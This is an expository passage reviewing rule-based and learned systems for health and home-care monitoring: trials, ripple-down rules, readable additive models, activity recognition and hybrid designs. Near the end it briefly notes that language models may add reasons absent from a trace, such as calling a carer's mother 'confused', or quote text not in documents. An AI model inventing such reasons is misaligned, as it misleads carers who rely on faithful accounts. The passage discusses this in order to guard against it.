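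In a review of seven trials, the most striking success came from a system that followed written rules. Nayak and colleagues gave adults with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant that asked for their morning glucose and adjusted their daily insulin using a procedure clinicians had approved in advance. After eight weeks, 81.3% had their glucose under control, compared with 25.0% of those whose clinicians managed the dose in the usual way. The assistant adjusted the dose an average of 7.3 times per person, compared with 1.6 times for the clinicians.

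That trial adjusted the dose using rules that never changed. It was small and did not compare the rules with a learned system. Still, it suggests that when experts know how a treatment should change with a patient's readings, they can write rules for this, and that much of the benefit may come from applying the rules often.

### Prompts that learn what gets people walking

The largest direct comparison of learned and rule-based recommendations is about exercise. Lee, Hegde and colleagues enrolled 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers for 60 days and analysed the 7,711 who met all the criteria (*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One group received no prompts. The other three received one message a day, at one of two times, from the same library of about 155 messages on six themes. These three groups differed only in how the software made its choices.

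The random group could get a message on any theme at any time. The fixed group answered a survey once, at the start, about what stopped them from exercising, and their answers determined how likely each theme was. The software subtracted each rating from 5 to get a barrier score and made themes with higher scores more likely. Somebody who rated planning at 2 and social support at 4 had scores of 3 and 1, so messages about planning were three times as likely as messages about social support, on both the first day and the sixtieth.

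In the learned group, a model predicted which of the 12 combinations of theme and time would most increase the person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to their own earlier pattern. Its inputs included the person's last seven days of walking and their reactions to earlier messages. The software sometimes chose a combination at random to keep testing the alternatives. Every week it recalculated the model's parameters from everyone's results, so the predictions reflected what had worked for other people as well as the person's own recent data.

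| Extra daily steps in the learned group, compared with | After one month | After two months (main outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | +296 | +210 |
| Random prompts | +218 | No significant difference |
| Fixed rules | +238 | No significant difference |

In the first month, the learned recommender led to two or three more minutes of walking a day than the written rules did. Lee and colleagues had chosen the second month as the main test, and by then the trial no longer showed an advantage. Some benefit may have remained, but it was hard to detect even with thousands of participants. No participant was over 60, and 86% were women, so the result may not carry over to home care.

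The fixed rules did not clearly beat random messages either, which is some of the best evidence that rules fail too when nobody updates them. Behaviour experts designed the rules, which used each person's own survey answers, but answers from the first day are a poor guide to what would get that person to go out seven weeks later.

*The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention* describes DIAMANTE, a trial that sent activity messages for six months. It compared messages chosen by a learned system with messages chosen at random and with weekly questions about mood. No group received messages chosen by written rules, so the trial cannot show how learned choices compare with rules.

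### Keeping rules current

Fixed rules also become outdated in hospitals. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) describes rule-based alerts as clinically useful but rigid, and hard to tune to the place where they are used. Dilekh, Benharzallah and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of preset schedules in *Dynamic Context-Aware Recommender System for Home Automation*, but add that many people worry about losing control when a house adapts by itself.

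The usual remedy is to make the rules easy to edit. *DigiHEALTH* keeps its rules separate from the program that runs them, so changing them in its authoring tool requires no reprogramming. Its developers use the same tool for advice on drinking, sleep and exercise and for the diets of hospital patients. Staff can also inspect the recommendations the rules have produced, so they may notice any that no longer fit.

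Even when rules are easy to edit, a change that fixes tonight's false alarm may silence a real one next month. Ripple-down rules address this risk by storing each correction with the case that prompted it. Paul Compton and his colleague Jansen proposed the method in 1988 after maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests.

Suppose the first rule alerts the daughter if her mother is not in bed by 10.30 p.m. On 3 March it did so correctly, because her mother had slipped in the bathroom, and the software stored that evening as a case. On 20 May it sends an alert while her mother is watching a late film. The correction then goes as follows:

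1. The daughter marks the alert as wrong and names something that sets this evening apart, such as the television being on.
2. The software drafts an exception to the rule, "unless the television is on".
3. It tests the exception on the stored cases that the rule got right. If the television was also on when her mother slipped, the exception would have silenced that alert, so the software rejects it.
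4. The daughter names another difference, such as movement in the lounge during the last ten minutes. This was absent on 3 March, so the software accepts the exception and stores it with the evening of 20 May.

The original rule stays as it was, and the exception applies only where that rule would have fired. The daughter only has to say what is different about one evening, which is much easier than writing a rule for all evenings. Compton and Jansen thought expertise works this way. They saw an expert's stated reason as a justification made up for the case at hand, which may not hold in another context.

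The stored case also improves the explanation. A trace can show that no alert went out because there was movement in the lounge, and that the exception dates from 20 May, when an alert interrupted a film. This is close to the design rationale that Clancey wanted rules to include.

The method depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and a missed alert is much harder to notice than a false one. The check also relies on the old cases still being right. If the software has stored ten evenings on which being up at 10.45 p.m. was a reason to worry, and her bedtime then moves to 11.30, those cases will block the edit she needs until somebody removes them.

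### Explaining last month's alert

A system that changes itself is harder to explain because the reason for last night's decision may not hold under today's settings. With the learner that closes a tenth of the gap, the expected bedtime on the third night after the change is 10.17 p.m., so the system sends an alert at 10.47. When the daughter asks about this alert two weeks after the change, the expected bedtime is 11.09 p.m. If the software replays the evening with its present settings, the replay produces no alert.

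The faithful answer is "at that time, the system expected her in bed by 10.17". The software can give this answer only if it has stored either the old value or the formula and every bedtime since the start. Advice about how to avoid an alert also goes out of date when the expected bedtime changes.

One number a night is easy to keep. Explaining a single message from the exercise trial would require keeping much more: that week's parameters (one of eight or nine versions over the 60 days), the person's inputs that morning, and whether the software was following the model or choosing at random. The software chose some messages at random to see what would happen, but a participant who received one about exercising with friends might well have assumed that it reflected something about her.

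Keeping the model version is not always enough to reproduce a grade. When Kim and colleagues ran their language-model agent five times on each of 100 readings, it gave the same grade every time for 83 of them. For the other 17, a rerun on the same data could give a different grade from the one the nurse saw. The operator therefore also has to store the original output and the records the agent consulted, though these show only what information the agent had.

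Edited rules need version records too. If the daughter moved the alert to midnight in June, an explanation of a May alert must cite the earlier rule. But a household's rules might change a few times a year rather than every night, and each change has a date and an author who can be asked why she made it.

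## Whether accuracy must be traded for explanation, and designs that combine both

Written rules did worse than learned models on the Ontario home care data and in the German heart failure trial, and in both cases the learned models were much harder to read. Results like these support a common argument:

1. The model that best fits care data is complex.
2. Nobody can read a complex model.
3. So explanation costs accuracy.

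If this argument is right, anyone selecting a system for the 82-year-old woman must choose between reasons her daughter can check and fewer missed emergencies. Whether the argument's first step is true depends mostly on the type of data.

### Records with meaningful columns

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and explanation a myth for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, diagnoses and recent falls. Rudin argues that when such data is well prepared, simple models often predict about as accurately as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. A chart of the trade-off by DARPA, the US defence research agency, plots no data and has no units on its axes.

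One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but a learned model with three short rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for typing errors. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 2% of forms with two entries.

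Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct problems in the data, which significantly improved the predictions. Rudin accepted that some high-stakes decision might require an unreadable model, but had not yet come across such a case.

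Much of the evidence from health care concerns additive models, which give each column its own curve:

score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(falls) + … + *f*₁₂(age, falls) + …

Training fits the curves, so the effect of age can rise slowly until 75 and steeply afterwards. The terms with two columns capture combinations. Suppose such a model estimates the woman's risk of a fall from a baseline of −3.0. Her age adds 0.6, a fall last year adds 1.1, and getting up three times a night adds 0.9. Her total score is −0.4, which the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)) converts to a risk of 40%. Without last year's fall, her risk would be 18%. An additive model computes its output by adding up these contributions, so no post-hoc method is needed to estimate them.

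### The asthma rule

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why a readable model may be safer as well as clearer. In the 1990s, a large US project tested ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same kind of data produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

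The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent them home. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too. They could have corrected that fault, but they rejected the networks because they had no good way to find any other faults.

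Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 of the project's patients, and it learned the same pattern. This time the pattern was visible in the asthma curve, which an expert could set to zero. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk on the same work, reports that the old rule learner had found no rule about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers believe the neural network had learned those patterns without anyone noticing. A readable model run beside an unreadable one can therefore reveal some of its faults and miss others.

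The asthma rule accurately explained the model's prediction, but it was a terrible reason to send a patient home. A home care model could make the same mistake. If people with dementia who live alone already get more visits, they may have fewer recorded accidents, and the model may then recommend fewer visits for them. A client's daughter might well object to the rule "living alone lowers the risk", but only if she or someone else sees it.

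### How much accuracy readability costs

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of ten models, trained on a US health survey of 442,067 respondents to identify people who had already had a heart attack. The table gives each model's AUC, for which guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression is a weighted sum without curves.

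| Outcome | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best less readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.8432 | 0.8576 | 0.8493 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.7523 | 0.7833 | 0.7835 |
| Past heart attack (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8440 |

The pneumonia row omits the neural networks from the 1990s, which scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on that dataset. The additive model achieved most of that improvement.

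In the heart study, the choice of columns affected AUC far more than the choice of model. Two columns recorded an earlier heart diagnosis and a chest scan, which are often consequences of a heart attack. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, and the ten models then differed by less than 0.005. A falls model with a column for "referred to the falls clinic" would look accurate for the same reason. If the model were additive, a reader could spot that column.

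Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the additive model's known contributions to test post-hoc methods. LIME's list of the ten most important columns shared only about six with the true list.

Readability made it easier to inspect how a gap in detection between men and women was corrected, but the correction did not require it. A single alarm threshold caught 89.0% of men's past heart attacks and 75.4% of women's. Editing the readable model's curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about one percentage point. Setting separate thresholds for men and women did the same for an unreadable model.

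Shorter models lose slightly more accuracy. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets from many fields. The additive model had the highest average AUC, 0.919, and a method that combines short learned rules had 0.912. The most compact model trailed by 1.4 points. On the 24 real-world datasets, an unreadable collection of trees beat the additive model by about 0.001.

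A readable model is sometimes noticeably less accurate. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of In-Hospital Falls in Adult Inpatients* compared logistic regression with three models that each combine many decision trees. The score was roughly the share of warnings that proved correct, averaged over all alarm thresholds. The best tree model scored 0.112 and logistic regression 0.066, so the readable model gave clearly worse warnings. The study did not test an additive model with curves, which might have closed some of the gap.

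These readable models were all learned from data, so their results support readability much more than they support rules that experts write by hand. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, a learned model of hospital falls outperformed the assessment tool that nurses were using, which had an AUC of only 0.657. The expert protocol in Ontario also did worse than learned models that used the same items. A care provider that wants reasons it can check would often do better to fit a readable model than to rely on rules written by experts.

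A middle course is for people to write the rules and take the thresholds from data. *Nonlinear Relationship Between Vital Signs and Hospitalization/Emergency Department Visits* applies an additive model to the records of older home healthcare patients in the United States to look for critical cut-offs in their vital signs. A nurse could then use a cut-off in a written alert.

The second step of the argument, that nobody can read a complex model, is also too strong. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, which a specialist could study in an afternoon. A carer at 1.15 in the morning could not do that, but software could show her the three largest contributions and indicate that there were others.

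### When the data are raw

Rudin's defence depends on meaningful columns, which raw data lack. A wrist sensor that takes 50 readings a second on three axes produces 1,500 numbers in ten seconds. No single number means "walking", and nearly all of them change if the person sets off half a second later, so a rule about the 200th reading would be useless.

Speech has the same problem, because the same words produce different sound waves each time they are spoken. Free text is easier because it consists of words, but a rule that searches for "fall" in care notes will flag "no falls this week" and miss "found her on the kitchen floor". Each exception needs another rule, so the rule set soon grows long.

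*Sensor-based human activity recognition using wrist and ankle wearables*, a 2026 study of nine daily activities, found that simple decision trees did about as well as other methods on test data from the same collection as the training data. On data from a separate session, the trees' accuracy dropped noticeably, while that of random forests and neural networks fell less. The study had few participants, but the result is what one would expect if simple trees fit chance patterns in one recording.

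Smart-home sensor data falls somewhere between a table and a raw stream. A person can understand "fridge door opened" on its own, but "motion in the hall" is hard to interpret without knowing what came before it. If it follows movement in the bedroom, it may be a trip to the toilet, and if it follows the front door opening, it may be a visitor. According to *MARAuder's Map* (2025), early systems recognised activities using logic and handcrafted rules about the order of events, and researchers later turned to learned models to overcome the limits of those rules.

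Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2026), in *DomusFM*, report how far learning has come. Their model first learns general patterns from several homes without labels, then adapts to a new home with a small number of labelled examples. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real activities that the model finds):

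F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With 30% of one home's data used for training, DomusFM scored 0.92, compared with 0.57 for an older neural network. Its scores across seven datasets ranged from 0.60 to 0.96. Removing the part that relates each event to its neighbours lowered its scores by 0.02 to 0.15, so context helps, but single events already contain a good deal of information.

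Knowledge-based systems can compete with learned ones when the sensors are informative. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living* (Civitarese et al., 2024) combines written rules with a language model. The rules turn sensor events into sentences, for example that a person opened the fridge and then stood near the stove. The language model then picks the most likely activity from a list, without any training examples from the home.

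| Data | Language model, no training examples | Best neural network, trained on 30% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Home B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| MARBLE, sessions with one person | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The language model was GPT-3.5, which is far out of date, so a current one might well do better. GPT-3.5 recognised people leaving home in the MARBLE data (0.71), where all three neural networks scored zero because they had seen too few examples. It was much worse at recognising someone setting the table (0.13 against 0.58). Early experiments also suggested that language models could not reliably recognise activities in homes with mostly motion sensors.

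The language model draws on common-sense knowledge from an enormous amount of text, so its success doesn't mean that a short rule set would also succeed. Neither Civitarese and colleagues nor Fiori and colleagues tested handwritten activity rules, so their figures don't show how much less accurate such rules would be. *Knowledge-Based Architecture for Recognising Activities of Older People* (Bennasar, Price and colleagues, 2019) uses written knowledge for kitchen and bathroom activities because labelled data from older people's homes are hard to collect, which is a good reason even if the rules are less accurate.

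A system can also apply knowledge first and learning afterwards. *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes systems that start with a language model when a home has no labelled data, then add a trained model as labels accumulate. *Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Context-Aware Human Activity Recognition* (2023) describes an approach that checks which activities are consistent with the person's surroundings and gives the results to a neural network as extra inputs. The check can accurately explain why an activity was implausible, but not why the network selected one plausible activity over another.

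### Learn what is happening, write down what to do

In many hybrid recommenders, a learned model turns raw signals into a fact, and a written rule determines the response.

Riboni, Bettini and colleagues combined statistical methods with expert knowledge in *SmartFABER* to look for early signs of cognitive decline. The earlier version, described in *Fine-grained Recognition of Abnormal Behaviors for Early Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2015), relied on cognitive neuroscientists' descriptions of abnormal routines. Clinicians see the history of anomalies on a dashboard. Riboni and colleagues tested SmartFABER in a laboratory and for several months in the home of one older person with mild cognitive impairment, and report that it compared well with other ways of recognising activities. One home is too few to show how well it would work in others.

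As with the fall-risk score, the trace of such a system explains the rule but not the learned fact behind it. This gap matters most when the detector is weak. In the MARBLE data, the best network scored 0.59 on taking medicines. If precision and recall were both 0.59, it would miss 41 of every 100 occasions, and a rule that reminds people about missed tablets could prompt someone to take a second dose. The real number of misses may be lower, because the score counts 16-second stretches rather than whole occasions. A pillbox that records when its lid opens would be a better basis for the rule, and the daughter could understand it.

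Suppose the system for the woman of 82 includes a learned "confusion score". It follows a written rule to phone her daughter if the front door opens between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. and the score is above 0.70. At 1.15 a.m. the door opens and the score is 0.82, so the system phones her daughter.

"The door rule fired" is a faithful explanation. "The system judged that she was confused" is accurate only as a loose name for a score above 0.70, and the trace does not explain where the 0.82 came from. The word "confused" is also too strong, because the sensors detect only what she does, whereas clinicians detect delirium, a sudden state of confusion, by assessing the person face to face. In *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding unusual patterns in home sensor data that are consistent with delirium, which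 they call a proof of concept.

Suppose the door opens on 100 nights and she is confused on 20 of them. If the model catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80, her daughter gets 24 calls, a third of them mistaken. The trace is much the same for all 24, so it cannot help the daughter identify the mistaken ones, which is what she most needs from an explanation.

Designers can shrink the unexplained part by first turning the signals into meaningful facts, such as how often she changed rooms and how long she has been up, and then computing the score with an additive model. The system could then truthfully report that 14 changes of room contributed most to the score. Because the additive model works from a table with meaningful columns, the loss of accuracy may be small.

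Written thresholds can also account for the model's uncertainty. *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* describes a traffic-light scheme for people with dementia that sorts a learned model's probabilities into confidence levels so that staff can concentrate on the clearest cases.

Alerts for the most dangerous situations should probably not depend on the learned score at all. A separate rule could trigger a call to the daughter whenever her mother goes out at night and does not return within five minutes. Serban, Horrocks and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies*, chose a rule-based algorithm for this problem. They report that about 60% of people with dementia wander.

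### Rules mined from one person's days

Software can also learn the rules themselves. Dalla Vecchia, Oliboni and Quintarelli (2024), in *ICARE*, describe an app that searches a person's Fitbit records for sequences that tend to precede good or bad sleep. One of its rules, paraphrased, is that if you did a lot of heavy activity and a medium amount of light activity both yesterday and today, you will sleep badly tonight.

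The software keeps a rule only if it passes thresholds for support and confidence. Support is the share of all days on which the whole pattern occurs, and confidence is how often the outcome follows when the conditions hold. Suppose that in 100 days the woman is very active on two consecutive days 20 times, and sleeps badly after 15 of those times. The rule has a support of 15% and a confidence of 75%. ICARE gives recent days more weight, so its rules can change with the person. It shows her what to do next, what to avoid, and the conditions behind the prediction.

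Those conditions faithfully explain the prediction, because the matching rule produced it, but they may be poor grounds for advice. If she sleeps badly on 70% of all nights, 75% is hardly worse than usual. Something else, such as a visit from her grandchildren, could cause both the activity and the bad night. Three kinds of activity at three levels over two days also allow more than 4,000 possible conditions, even without including the weather, and in a few months of data some of them will precede bad sleep by chance.

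Dalla Vecchia and colleagues collected data from four users and interviewed them to see whether the rules seemed right. Different things mattered for different people's sleep, such as the weather for one person and whether it was a weekday or weekend for another. They give no figures for how accurately ICARE predicts sleep, and they did not test whether following its advice improves sleep.

When no rule passes the thresholds, ICARE may make no suggestion. This lowers its coverage but avoids presenting a guess as a supported suggestion. Its explanations would be much more useful with a simple comparison to all days, such as "You slept badly after 15 of 20 days like this, and after 70 of all 100 days." The user's daughter could then see at once that the pattern is weak.

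### Rules with probabilities

*Improving Work Life Conditions via Portable Knowledge-Driven Recommender System* (Atzori, Barenghi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the European project WorkingAge advises older workers on their health. Learned models estimate things like posture and stress from cameras, microphones and other sensors. Experts wrote the rules that turn these estimates into advice. The project attached probabilities to both rules and facts.

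In their example, a rule with a reliability of 0.9 suggests a short break if it is morning and the worker is stressed. The time is certain, and the learned model is 70% sure about the stress. The probability of showing the advice is

0.9 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.63

The system can faithfully report each of the three numbers and the rule that multiplied them. This is more informative than a plain trace, which would present "stressed" as a fact. But the 0.7 comes from a learned model, and the rule does not show how that model produced it. A user could also easily misread 0.63 as the chance that a break will help, just as doctors could misread MYCIN's certainty factors.

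WorkingAge also adjusts its rules to the user's reactions. Each rule starts with a reliability of 1, and the software updates it using the share of past suggestions that the person accepted:

new reliability = *η* × share accepted + (1 − *η*) × old reliability

Here *η* sets how fast the system adapts. If *η* is 0.2 and the person rejects every suggestion, the reliability falls to 0.8 after one update and to 0.11 after ten. That is sensible for an office worker who hates stretching exercises, but if a woman with dementia always refuses a glass of water, the system would almost stop giving her a reminder she needs.

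The meaning of the reliability number also changes. An expert might read it as how sound a rule is, but after a few weeks it largely measures how often the person has accepted the advice. A second, slower update partly corrects for this by favouring rules whose accepted advice coincides with improvements in the person's measurements. A clear explanation would have to include the history, as in "This reminder is now rare because you declined it ten times." A carer could also use that explanation to see which reminders to restore.

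Atzori and colleagues were still working with about 90 workers over 50 when they described the project, and they report no results on health effects. The design makes uncertainty visible, but it is not yet known whether this leads to better advice.

### Rules and language models

Civitarese and colleagues' activity recogniser uses written rules to turn sensor data into text for a language model. Fixed rules produce the sentences about what happened, so these stay close to the sensor data, but the model's reasons for choosing an activity are not guaranteed to. Even the rule-based sentences go slightly beyond the evidence. They describe the person opening the fridge rather than the fridge sensor reacting, because language models have probably seen more text of that kind, and they are false if a neighbour opened it. Civitarese and colleagues avoided this problem in the MARBLE data by using only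 the sessions with one person.

Reversing the order would keep more of the explanation faithful. A language model could draft a rule, a person could approve it, and only the approved rule would run in the home. The trace would then be as faithful as any other rule trace, regardless of how the model produced the draft.

The value of a user's approval depends on how well she can check what a proposed rule will do. Suppose the daughter types, "Tell me if Mum goes out at night, but not when she lets the cat in." The model proposes a rule that phones her if the front door stays open for more than two minutes between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. This deals with the cat, but if her mother goes out and closes the door behind her, no one gets a call. The daughter might miss this if she only read the rule. She would be more likely to notice if the software tested the rule on an imaginary night, as ACCENT's question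 tool can, and showed that no call was made.

A language model could also put a finished trace into plain words, in the carer's own language. This would help carers who struggle with forms and codes. However, the model might add a reason that isn't in the trace. If a door opened at 1.15 and the resident has dementia, the model could easily write "your mother seemed confused and tried to leave", when the trace records only that the door opened at that time. Language models in *SAE-Audit* similarly gave some quotations that were not in the documents.

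Fixed sentences with blanks for the time, the door and the action would avoid invented reasons but would sound stilted. A compromise is to let the model write freely, then have separate software reject any sentence that mentions a fact missing from the trace. Such a filter would catch "confused" fairly easily. "Tried to leave" would be harder to catch, because it looks like a description of the door opening but adds an intention that no sensor recorded.
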